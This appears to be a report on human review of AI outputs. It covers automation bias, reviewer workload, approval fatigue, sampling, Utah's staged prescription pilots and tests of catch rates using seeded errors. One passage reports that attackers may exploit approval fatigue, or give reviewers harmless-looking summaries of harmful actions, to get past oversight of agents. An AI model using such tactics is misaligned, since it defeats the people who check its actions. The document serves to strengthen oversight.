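Reviewers need to catch errors, but they can also spoil good output. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* gives the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary.

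Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was stronger alone. In one set of experiments, people classified bird photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People and AI together also did worse in tasks with a fixed set of options, such as granting or refusing a loan, than in tasks where people created something.

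In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies. This produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, and by a wider margin than before (*g* = −0.35). The researchers audited only small samples of the agents' work, so individual figures may contain errors, but the pattern matches the earlier one.

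In a medical trial published in 2024, 50 physicians each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Physicians who had a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who didn't scored 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

These averages suggest that the lender should not expect an officer's review to improve every recommendation. An officer adds most by checking what the model did not have or may have misread, such as an original document or a recent change in the applicant's job. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI also did better when each handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation.

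### What reduces the problem

Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer should weaken anchoring but does not eliminate it. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study always answered first, yet they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Judging first adds little work to a loan review, because the officer has to read the payslips anyway.

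**Evidence and explanations.** Explanations can make reviewers more likely to approve faulty output. *AI Consilium* cites one study in which physicians agreed more with diagnoses that came with explanations, even though the explanations contained errors, and another in which visual explanations did not undo the harm from a biased AI. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found no significant benefit from explanations. Their 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but this could be because people follow a good AI more often. A link to the payslip is safer than a paragraph about why the income is too low, because the officer can compare the payslip with the model's figure.

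Explanations may help more when people find out afterwards whether they were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Where people got explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). Where people got both, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.3), but its interval included zero, and no study had assigned feedback at random. The lender would find it hard to give feedback on refusals, because it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It could have a second officer decide some of those files independently, then have the two officers discuss any differences.

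**Warnings about particular outputs.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians reviewed six cases, three with deliberate errors in the AI's recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The lender would have to pay for the extra models, and a green light on a wrong output could mislead reviewers. Withholding doubtful outputs also has a drawback. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that it increased false negatives.

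**Accountability and pay.** Experiments have mostly tested financial incentives, which only roughly approximate being held accountable for a bad approval. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and an AI that was sometimes wrong. According to Shimabukuro (2026), paying people for accuracy and giving them immediate feedback raised the rate at which they overrode wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%, still less than half. In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, small rewards and penalties raised the share of correct answers among people with AI from 11% to 16%. Beck and colleagues found no effect from a bonus for the most accurate 10%, perhaps because the bonus was only £0.75 or because the task was too hard for extra effort to help.

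**Training and rotation.** Encountering AI mistakes may make reviewers more careful than being told that AI makes them. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), law students who had repeatedly come across fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for those who had not. The survey was small, and careful students may simply find more fabrications. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals, but did not test either. Rotation might interrupt habituation, but each new reviewer would need time to learn the work and the model's usual mistakes.

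### Rejecting good output

Some reviewers have the opposite problem and dismiss advice they should take. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians a diagnostic signal, described either as an AI prediction or as an equally accurate, familiar dipstick test. The physicians changed their view 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight. Access to the predictions did not improve their performance on average, but more information about the patient did.

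Professional pride may be one reason. Researchers writing for the Illinois CPA Society (2026) link experienced auditors' resistance to AI-supported advice with a feeling that such advice threatens their professional identity.

A person can also rely too little on AI and still check too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight overall, yet put in less effort when the AI was confident.

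Making reviewers more suspicious can help them catch more faulty outputs, but it can also lead them to wrongly change more good ones. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, but four of the seven figures that counted towards the result were wrong, so suspicion was usually justified. Suppose a trusting reviewer catches 60% of faulty outputs and wrongly changes 10% of good ones, while a suspicious reviewer catches 80% and wrongly changes 20%. If four in seven outputs are faulty, the suspicious reviewer handles 80% of all outputs correctly and the trusting one 73%.

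If only 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, the trusting reviewer handles 885 correctly and the suspicious one 800. The suspicious reviewer stops ten more faulty outputs but spoils 95 more good ones. The lender might accept that trade-off on loan refusals if a second officer checks each change before it takes effect, but it would not be worthwhile for meeting summaries.

### How far the experiments apply to companies

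People doing their own jobs seem less prone to automation bias than people doing a task for a researcher. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The evidence was much weaker in studies that did find the bias among experts on realistic tasks.

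Some recent medical studies found little harm. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted an AI's error and became less accurate in 0.2% of observations. That figure includes the many observations in which the AI was presumably right, so it does not show how often pathologists caught the AI's errors. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's report from those of physicians who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show whether the physicians caught the chatbot's mistakes.

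Corporate reviewers could do better or worse than these participants. They know their own files, can ask a colleague and may face the consequences of a mistake. But they also review for months instead of an hour, often with targets to meet. Researchers typically make a third or a half of the outputs faulty, whereas a good business system might be wrong once in fifty cases, so its reviewers get far more practice at approving than at rejecting. The lender therefore has to measure its own catch rate instead of using one from a medical trial.

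## How much a reviewer can check, and when sampling is enough

Even a careful reviewer has a limited number of minutes in a day. A company can work out how many reviewers it needs:

reviewers = (outputs per day × minutes per proper review) ÷ minutes available per reviewer

Suppose each of the lender's reviewers has 360 minutes a day for reviewing, and a proper review of a reply about a disputed refund takes 12 minutes. One person can review 30 replies a day. If 120 arrive each day, the lender needs four reviewers. With only one, either each reply gets 3 minutes or 90 go unreviewed.

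The minutes per review should include time spent on repairs. Occasional rewrites raise the average time for a simple complaint reply from 4 minutes to 5.2, so one person can handle 69 a day instead of 90. The lender also needs spare reviewer time, because a reviewer who can only just handle an average day will fall behind on a busy one and may hurry to catch up.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the same condition as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the volume of outputs, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs, and *C* is the reviewer time available. When *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, reviewers skip some outputs or check each one less thoroughly, and they detect a smaller share of the errors. Managers may not notice, because they learn only of the errors that somebody finds.

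Naito's model is theoretical, but it draws on research into patent examiners. Examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. But the effect of time pressure may vary with the task. In the experiment with tissue samples, it made experts' errors larger without making experts abandon correct judgements more often.

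### How the tier threshold sets the queue

The lender gives a full review to refund disputes of £50 or more. Suppose that produces 30 replies a day for its one reviewer. After a bad mistake over a £30 refund, a manager lowers the threshold to £20, and the queue grows to 120. These invented figures show what could happen:

| | Threshold of £50 | Threshold of £20 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in the queue | 30 | 120 |
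| Faulty replies among them | 3 | 5 |
| Minutes per reply | 12 | 3 |
| Share of faults caught | 80% | 30% |
| Faults caught per day | 2.4 | 1.5 |

The lender now reviews four times as many replies but catches fewer faults. It also catches fewer of the expensive ones, because the three faulty replies about large refunds get the same hurried check as the rest. For the lower threshold to catch more faults overall, the reviewer would have to catch more than 48% of them while spending 3 minutes on each reply.

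This result assumes that the lender adds no reviewing time, that the reviewer spreads the time evenly, and that the extra replies contain fewer faults each than the original 30. A reviewer who gave the 30 largest disputes 12 minutes each and ignored the rest would still catch 2.4 faults. If the extra replies were as faulty as the original 30, and the catch rate fell exactly in proportion to the time per reply, the reviewer would catch the same number at either threshold.

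The most important factor is how the catch rate changes with the time spent on each review. If a glance finds most faults, as it might with misspelt names, reviewers catch more by spreading their time over more outputs. But a 3-minute review catches almost nothing if the reviewer needs two minutes to open the customer's account before they can find any fault. Disputed refunds are closer to the second case, so the lender should add reviewers before it lowers the threshold.

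### When one company doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling each engineer's output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Across the company, total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

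The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

Because the volume of pull requests tripled, the number with human comments still rose by about two-thirds, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The steady three commented reviews a month may mean that reviewers had reached their limit for careful work, though a reviewer can also read code closely and leave no comment.

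Despite this, the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. The data cannot distinguish between three possible explanations: the company had been reviewing more than it needed to, the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or faults got through and nobody had found them yet.

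He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. They warn that reverts miss some defects and incidents, as well as code that is hard to maintain. Someone also has to notice a fault before reverting it, and people were reviewing a smaller share of the changes. The result comes from one company with unlimited AI budgets, so other companies may see different results.

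The lender would learn even less from a flat reversal rate on its loan refusals. Users usually complain when software breaks, but an applicant may never find out that the model misread their payslip. The refusal then stands, and the error doesn't raise the reversal rate.

Public software projects also show gaps in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. The review rate fell below 30% for a group they call "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once. Their rate was already only about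 50% before coding agents were in use, so AI does not explain the whole difference.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to check each request less carefully as the number of requests grows. AI agents make it worse if they ask for permission at every step. An agent that corrects a late fee might ask four times, before opening the account, calculating the refund, posting the payment and emailing the customer, so fifty corrections would produce 200 requests.

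In a consultation on agent security run by US standards officials, the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both warned that users get used to confirmation prompts and start approving actions without scrutiny. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that agents should send only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a human reviewer.

All three companies have an interest in this argument because they sell AI agents, and customers may prefer agents that interrupt them less. Still, the growth in silent approvals at the software company fits the three companies' account. Anthropic also found in usage data that experienced users let its agents act without approval more often than newer users did, but interrupted them more often too. Experienced users seem to have replaced some approval with monitoring.

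Monitoring is also limited, because a person can stop only what they notice in time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways groups of agents can fail. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit approval fatigue, or to give reviewers harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

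### Ways to shorten the queue

The lender with 120 replies and one reviewer could raise the threshold immediately and at no cost. Microsoft proposes a version of this. Raising the threshold makes sense if tests show that the outputs below the new one are rarely wrong or do little harm. But a staff shortage does not make a wrongly refused £60 refund less harmful. If the lender moves an output to a lower tier only because nobody has time to check it, the tier no longer reflects the risk.

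Hiring three more reviewers keeps every review at 12 minutes, but only until the review load outgrows them. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the capacity delays an overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Slowing the growth would gain the lender much more time, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before an overload.

This calculation applies to institutions that cannot control how much people send them. The Japan Patent Office, for example, received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A lender can decide how many marketing emails its model drafts, but it cannot stop customers from using chatbots to write more and longer complaints.

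The lender can also release only as many outputs as its reviewers can check. Naito proposes capping the review load instead of the number of documents, and estimating that load from things a computer can count, such as pages and references. A sixty-page loan file would then use more of the day's limit than a five-page one. In simulations with assumed figures, a cap delayed overload by a median of three years compared with added review capacity alone. A cap also makes people wait, which hardly matters for marketing emails, but a customer with a complaint may need an answer this week.

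A person can approve an agent's plan instead of each step. Suppose the lender wrongly charged 400 customers a late fee on a bank holiday, and its agent takes four steps to refund each one. A manager who approved every step would face 1,600 requests. The manager could instead spend an hour checking the plan, including which customers qualify, how the agent will calculate each refund and what the total should be. That hour would also include opening a dozen accounts to see whether the plan fits them. The approval covers only what the manager foresaw, so software should stop the agent if a refund exceeds the agreed amount or an account is not on the list. A person should still separately approve any step that nobody can undo.

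Automated pre-checks can send back drafts with obvious faults before a reviewer spends time on them. Fixed rules, such as one that flags any refund larger than the fees the customer paid, take few resources to run. A second AI model can look for subtler faults, but someone may have to check its findings. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers checked whether AI comments on the code they reviewed were valid. The researchers found no support for the idea that AI review removes the problem of having too much to review, but their data show only correlations, and overloaded teams may be the ones that adopt it. Reviewers may also look less closely at drafts that have passed a pre-check.

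### What a sample can find

With sampling, the lender gives some outputs a full review and releases the rest without one. This works well for systematic faults, which repeat across many outputs. It is a poor way to find a single bad case. The table gives the chance that a random sample from 1,000 outputs includes at least one faulty one:

| Outputs sampled | 50 faulty | 5 faulty | 1 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
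| 60 | 96% | 27% | 6% |
| 100 | over 99% | 41% | 10% |
| 300 | almost 100% | 83% | 30% |

If the model applies an outdated late fee in one reply out of twenty, a sample of 60 replies will almost certainly include an example. But even a sample of 300 will probably miss a single reply that sends one customer's bank details to another.

The reviewer also has to recognise the fault. If reviewers notice only 60% of the faulty replies they read, the 96% in the table falls to about 84%. A random sample can also include too few cases from a small group. If 40 of the 1,000 outputs concern self-employed applicants, a sample of 60 will contain two or three on average. The lender should take a separate sample from any group where it suspects the model is weaker.

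A lender that holds back the whole batch until the sample passes can stop a systematic fault before it reaches anyone. If the replies have already gone out, the lender has to trace and correct the others with the same fault, so it needs to keep records even of replies that nobody reviewed.

The State of Oregon accepts sampling for repetitive work such as reading scanned text, while the ICO's draft guidance rejects spot checks for significant decisions about people. These positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of output. Scanning errors tend to repeat, and staff can usually rescan a batch. But if a lender wrongly refuses someone a loan, checking another applicant's file does not help that person.

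Sampling therefore suits email labels, archive scans and meeting summaries, where the same errors recur and staff can correct them later. Loan refusals and dismissals need individual review. For small refund disputes, which fall between the two, the lender could review every reply that refuses a refund and sample those that grant one in full.

How much a reviewer should check depends more on how the output is used than on the technique that produced it. A lender scanning old letters for its archive only needs to check a sample. But if it scans payslips and feeds the figures into its credit model, a misread digit can lead to someone being refused a loan, so the loan officer should compare the figure with the payslip in every case.

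### Utah's prescription pilot

A pilot in Utah relaxes human review in stages. An AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. It can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
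- In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
- In the third stage, a physician reviews a sample each week.

Only the first stage is a sign-off rule. In the second, the physician can correct a mistake, but the patient may already have started the treatment. A day's delay probably does little harm with a skin cream, but if the lender reviewed refusals a day late, an applicant could have lost a house by then.

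Cost is one reason to relax the review. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month, which pays for little of a physician's time.

**From approval to later review.** Reaching 100 patients is not in itself evidence that the AI is accurate. If physicians find no serious fault in *n* cases, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With 100 clean cases, that upper limit is 3%, or 15 serious faults among the next 500 patients. The limit is higher if the physicians overlook some faults. A company should decide what fault rate it can accept, then calculate how many cases to review. If it can accept 1%, it needs about 300 clean cases.

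Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's treatment recommendations in real cases. That is encouraging, but clinicians who saw the recommendation first may have agreed too easily. If disagreement continued at nearly 4%, up to 20 of the 500 patients in the second stage would get a treatment that a clinician would have changed, though some of those changes might be matters of preference. Before the first step, the company should show that the disagreements were minor and that the clinicians had formed their own view before they saw the AI's.

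An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, has a better counting rule. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting by class matters because 250 good renewals of one kind of drug are little evidence that the AI handles another kind well.

By the time it moves from daily review to a weekly sample, the company should have evidence from outside the review, such as side effects, complaints and whether patients improved. It should also know how quickly physicians found mistakes and whether they corrected them before patients were harmed. The cases should include the less common patients for whom the AI is most likely to be wrong. A serious fault, a new model version or a new treatment should send the system back to the first stage, because the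 earlier results may no longer apply.

ASCO's account defines the stages by patient numbers and mentions no fault rate that the AI must meet. However, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) binds Nolla Health to a safety protocol, which may set further conditions. All the parties must approve any change to it in writing, so the company cannot loosen the review on its own. Utah has also brought in outside evaluators for its new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

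Critics object to the approach itself. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately. It warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A sample would reveal this only if physicians asked whether the drug was still right for the patient, not just whether the AI had followed the renewal rules. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, cites a concern in medical journals that staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous", as a weekly sample does.

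Utah's draft law defines meaningful review similarly. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises the text, which the state published on 24 November for its 2027 legislative session. A clinician would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Checking a sample or checking afterwards would not count, and neither would review by a clinician with too many outputs or too little time to judge each one. A hospital might therefore have to calculate how many outputs its clinicians have time to review.

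The draft would still allow systems without meaningful review, but only under a temporary agreement with the state. Later stages like those of the acne pilot could continue under such an agreement. The lender could be equally open in its records. If it reviews only a sample of its small-refund replies, it should mark the rest as "released without review" so that a later auditor does not assume they were approved.

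## How to test whether review catches errors

The lender's decisions about thresholds, staffing and samples depend on how many faulty outputs its reviewers catch. Its approval records don't show this number, because an approved faulty reply looks the same as an approved good one until somebody finds the fault. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, therefore treats human review as a control that itself needs testing.

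### Three rates that describe a review

- The error rate, *e*, is the share of AI outputs that are faulty before review.
- The catch rate, *d*, is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer stops or corrects.
- The false-rejection rate, *f*, is the share of good outputs that the reviewer rejects or materially changes.

The override rate combines the faults caught with the good outputs rejected:

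override rate = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Among the outputs that the reviewer approves, the share that is faulty is:

*e*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose the lender's model drafts 1,000 complaint replies, with *e* = 5%, *d* = 60% and *f* = 2%:

| | Overridden | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty replies | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Good replies | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |

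The override rate is 4.9%. Of the 951 replies released as drafted, 20 (about 2.1%) are faulty. Review has more than halved the share of faulty replies, but staff have also redone 19 replies that were fine.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes counting the errors a reviewer corrects, the errors they accept, the correct outputs they needlessly change and the ambiguous cases they escalate. The formulas have no separate term for escalation. The lender can count an escalated reply as an override, because the reviewer stopped it, and check later whether the escalation was necessary.

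### What an override rate can prove

Very different reviewers can have the same override rate. Here are three who each override 49 of the 1,000 replies:

| Reviewer | Faulty replies caught | Good replies rejected | Faulty share of approved replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the account | 30 | 19 | 2.1% |
| Mostly fixes the wording | 10 | 39 | 4.2% |
| Rejects at random | 2 or 3 | 46 or 47 | 5.0% |

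An override rate of zero can be more informative if the lender knows how often its model is wrong. Suppose 4% of outputs are faulty and the reviewer catches all of them. The chance of no overrides in 100 reviews is 0.96^100, or about 1.7%, so 100 straight approvals would be suspicious. But if only 0.5% are faulty, a perfect reviewer would approve all 100 about 61% of the time.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual article about AI in software security, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing". This is too strong for a short run of approvals. If *e* is the share of outputs that are faulty and *d* is the share of those the reviewer catches, the chance of an unbroken run of approvals falls below 5% after about 3/(*ed*) reviews. For a reviewer who catches every error, that means 75 reviews if 4% of outputs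 are faulty and 600 if 0.5% are.

The lender cannot estimate the model's error rate from the reviewer's overrides, because a careless reviewer would miss errors and make the model look accurate. It has to check a random sample of drafts against the customers' accounts before the reviewer sees the drafts. In its audit toolkit, the ICO asks organisations to document the method and size of such samples and their target accuracy.

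According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the UK regulator wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the AI and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition is needed to identify rubber-stamping, because a careful reviewer will also approve nearly everything when the outputs are nearly always right.

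A high override rate is also ambiguous. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording work shared between people and AI agents, distinguishes overrides that refine how a decision is expressed from those that replace it. Softening an apology is a refinement, while cutting a refund from £24 to £12 is a replacement. If the lender logs both as "changed", a reviewer who polishes every sentence will seem more vigilant than one who corrects the refunds. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight and recommends reviewing individual cases as well.

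### Seeded errors

The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to place known faults, called seeded errors, in the review queue. The ICO suggests a similar test, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. The lender could copy a closed complaint, change the correct £12 refund to £24, and see whether the reviewer notices.

If the reviewer catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 46% and 88%. More seeds narrow the range slowly:

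| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 46% to 88% |
| 50 | 35 | 55% to 82% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 79% |

If each seed takes 20 minutes to write, 12 to review and 5 to discuss, 20 seeds take about 12 hours of staff time. A firm with one or two reviewers could probably manage two a week, or 20 in ten weeks and about 100 in a year.

Twenty seeded errors are too few to show whether reviewers meet a target catch rate of, say, 80%, but they are enough to detect rubber-stamping, because a reviewer who catches 2 of 20 probably has a true catch rate below a third. To reliably tell a reviewer who catches 60% of errors from one who catches 80%, the lender would need roughly 80 seeded errors for each reviewer, so a small firm should pool its reviewers' results.

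The share of planted errors that reviewers catch depends heavily on which errors the company plants. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced defects that the automatic checks did not reveal. They found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%), but the share ranged from 8% on one programming task to 75% on another.

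Tests of AI reviewers also show that the catch rate can depend on how obvious the planted errors are. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), the first 100 errors planted in psychology papers were so basic that AI models found them too easily. The harder replacements included deleted text. The best system caught 71 of these 100, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also found that most systems caught more errors when the errors were more blatant.

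The lender should therefore plant the kinds of errors its model makes, and report the catch rate for each kind. Some planted errors should be omissions, such as a file summary that leaves out the applicant's missed mortgage payment, to test whether reviewers go back to the file.

Even realistic seeded faults may be easier to catch than the model's own, a risk that *Counting the Bandages* (2026) also notes. To check for this, Ghanem proposes dividing reviewers' miss rate on the AI's own faults by their miss rate on seeded faults. If the lender's reviewers miss 30% of seeded faults but 60% of the model's own, the ratio is 2, and the seeded test makes them look better than they are. Ghanem expects a higher ratio when reviewers see the AI's answer before forming a view, but has not tested this.

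**Skill and caution.** A reviewer can catch every seed by rejecting everything. The lender should therefore mix in outputs it knows to be good, and measure false rejections too. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) combines the two rates using signal detection theory, a standard way to separate how well people distinguish two things from how readily they raise an alarm. In this section's symbols:

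sensitivity = *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*)

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A reviewer who catches 60% of faults and rejects 2% of good outputs scores 2.3. One who catches 80% but rejects 20% of good outputs scores only 1.7. The second reviewer catches more faults because they reject outputs more readily, not because they are better at telling faulty outputs from good ones. (If a reviewer catches every seeded fault, the formula gives infinity, so testers add 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number seeded.) *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual figures for accuracy and agreement can hide a shift in how readily reviewers reject outputs.

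How readily a reviewer should reject an output depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. At an error rate of 5%, there are 19 good outputs for every faulty one. Ignoring any benefits from correct decisions, the reviewer should lean toward approval unless missing a fault does more than 19 times as much harm as a needless rejection. Missing a wrongly refused mortgage could easily do that much harm, but missing a clumsy meeting summary would not.

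### Keeping seeded errors away from customers

Some reviewers will approve an output with a planted error, and the lender must not then send that output. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a test of an approval gate becomes an incident if the test's result can change the live system.

The safest seed concerns a fictional customer whose email address and bank account belong to the lender. The software should keep a list of seeds hidden from reviewers, check each output against it immediately before release, and discard any match, even if a reviewer has edited it. Staff should test this safeguard with a harmless message first. They should never put a false figure in a real applicant's file, because somebody might forget to remove it.

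After each seed, the lender should tell the reviewer the result, remove the case from its business statistics and label the record as a test. Whoever receives escalated cases also needs to know about the seeds, or they may investigate a customer who does not exist. A firm whose software cannot block a release can run the test on a separate copy of the system. Reviewers will probably realise it is a test, so their catch rate may be higher than usual.

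### The precedent in airport baggage screening

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Their X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of real bags and record whether the security officer notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require the system. At many airports, EU rules require officers who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

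The average hit rate for planted threats was 88% at the European airport studied, and about 80% and 90% in earlier studies. Hit rates do not show how often screeners stop a harmless bag, which is one of the four outcomes set out in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*.

Making test items realistic is a persistent difficulty. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into bags. Screeners who learn to spot fakes can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. The lender would have the same problem if a seeded complaint had an unusually tidy account history.

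The planted images also change how well officers search. People miss more threats when threats are rare, and the planted images make threats appear more often and give officers regular feedback. A lender that plants errors in its review queue may therefore improve its reviewers' work, but a catch rate from one month of testing may not hold once the testing stops. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. Practice may explain part of the rise.

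### Reviewing real cases twice

In a blind second review, another qualified person decides the same case without knowing what the first reviewer decided. Suppose two people separately review 400 replies. The first finds 12 faults and the second finds 15, and 9 of these faults were found by both. The first reviewer caught 9 of the 15 faults that the second found, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. The estimated total is 12 × 15 ÷ 9 = 20 faults. Together they found 18, so they both missed about two.

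This estimate assumes that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If both tend to miss the same difficult cases, the estimate misses some of the remaining faults and makes the catch rate look too high. The method also takes longer than seeding. At 12 minutes a reply, the second reviewer needs 80 hours to check enough replies to cover about 20 real faults, whereas 20 seeds take about 12 hours. But the lender learns about faults it would not have thought to plant.

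Rechecking every override and a sample of approvals takes less work. In the example with 1,000 replies, rechecking the 49 overrides would separate the 30 real catches from the 19 needless rejections. A random sample of 200 approvals would contain about four of the 20 missed faults. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of cases where reviewers agreed with the AI to check for rubber-stamping. The lender can keep the second reviewer blind by mixing overrides with approvals and hiding the earlier decisions.

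Two reviewers who agree can both be wrong. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had eight configurations of one AI model sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister by topic. On 191 of them, all eight chose the same topic, but it differed from the one human coders had chosen. A company that uses another AI model as its second reviewer should not take the two models' agreement as proof that an output is correct, especially if the models are closely related. When reviewers disagree, someone should settle the case by checking the original documents instead of taking a vote.

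### Initial views, later outcomes and review time

The lender can count how often reviewers first disagree with the AI and then switch to its answer, but the count is useful only if the software hides that answer until they have recorded their own. The lender can then recheck a sample of the switches to find out whether each one corrected the reviewer's mistake or replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

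Complaints and reversed decisions are easy to collect, but they reveal some mistakes much better than others. Customers may complain if they receive £12 too little but usually won't if they receive £12 too much.
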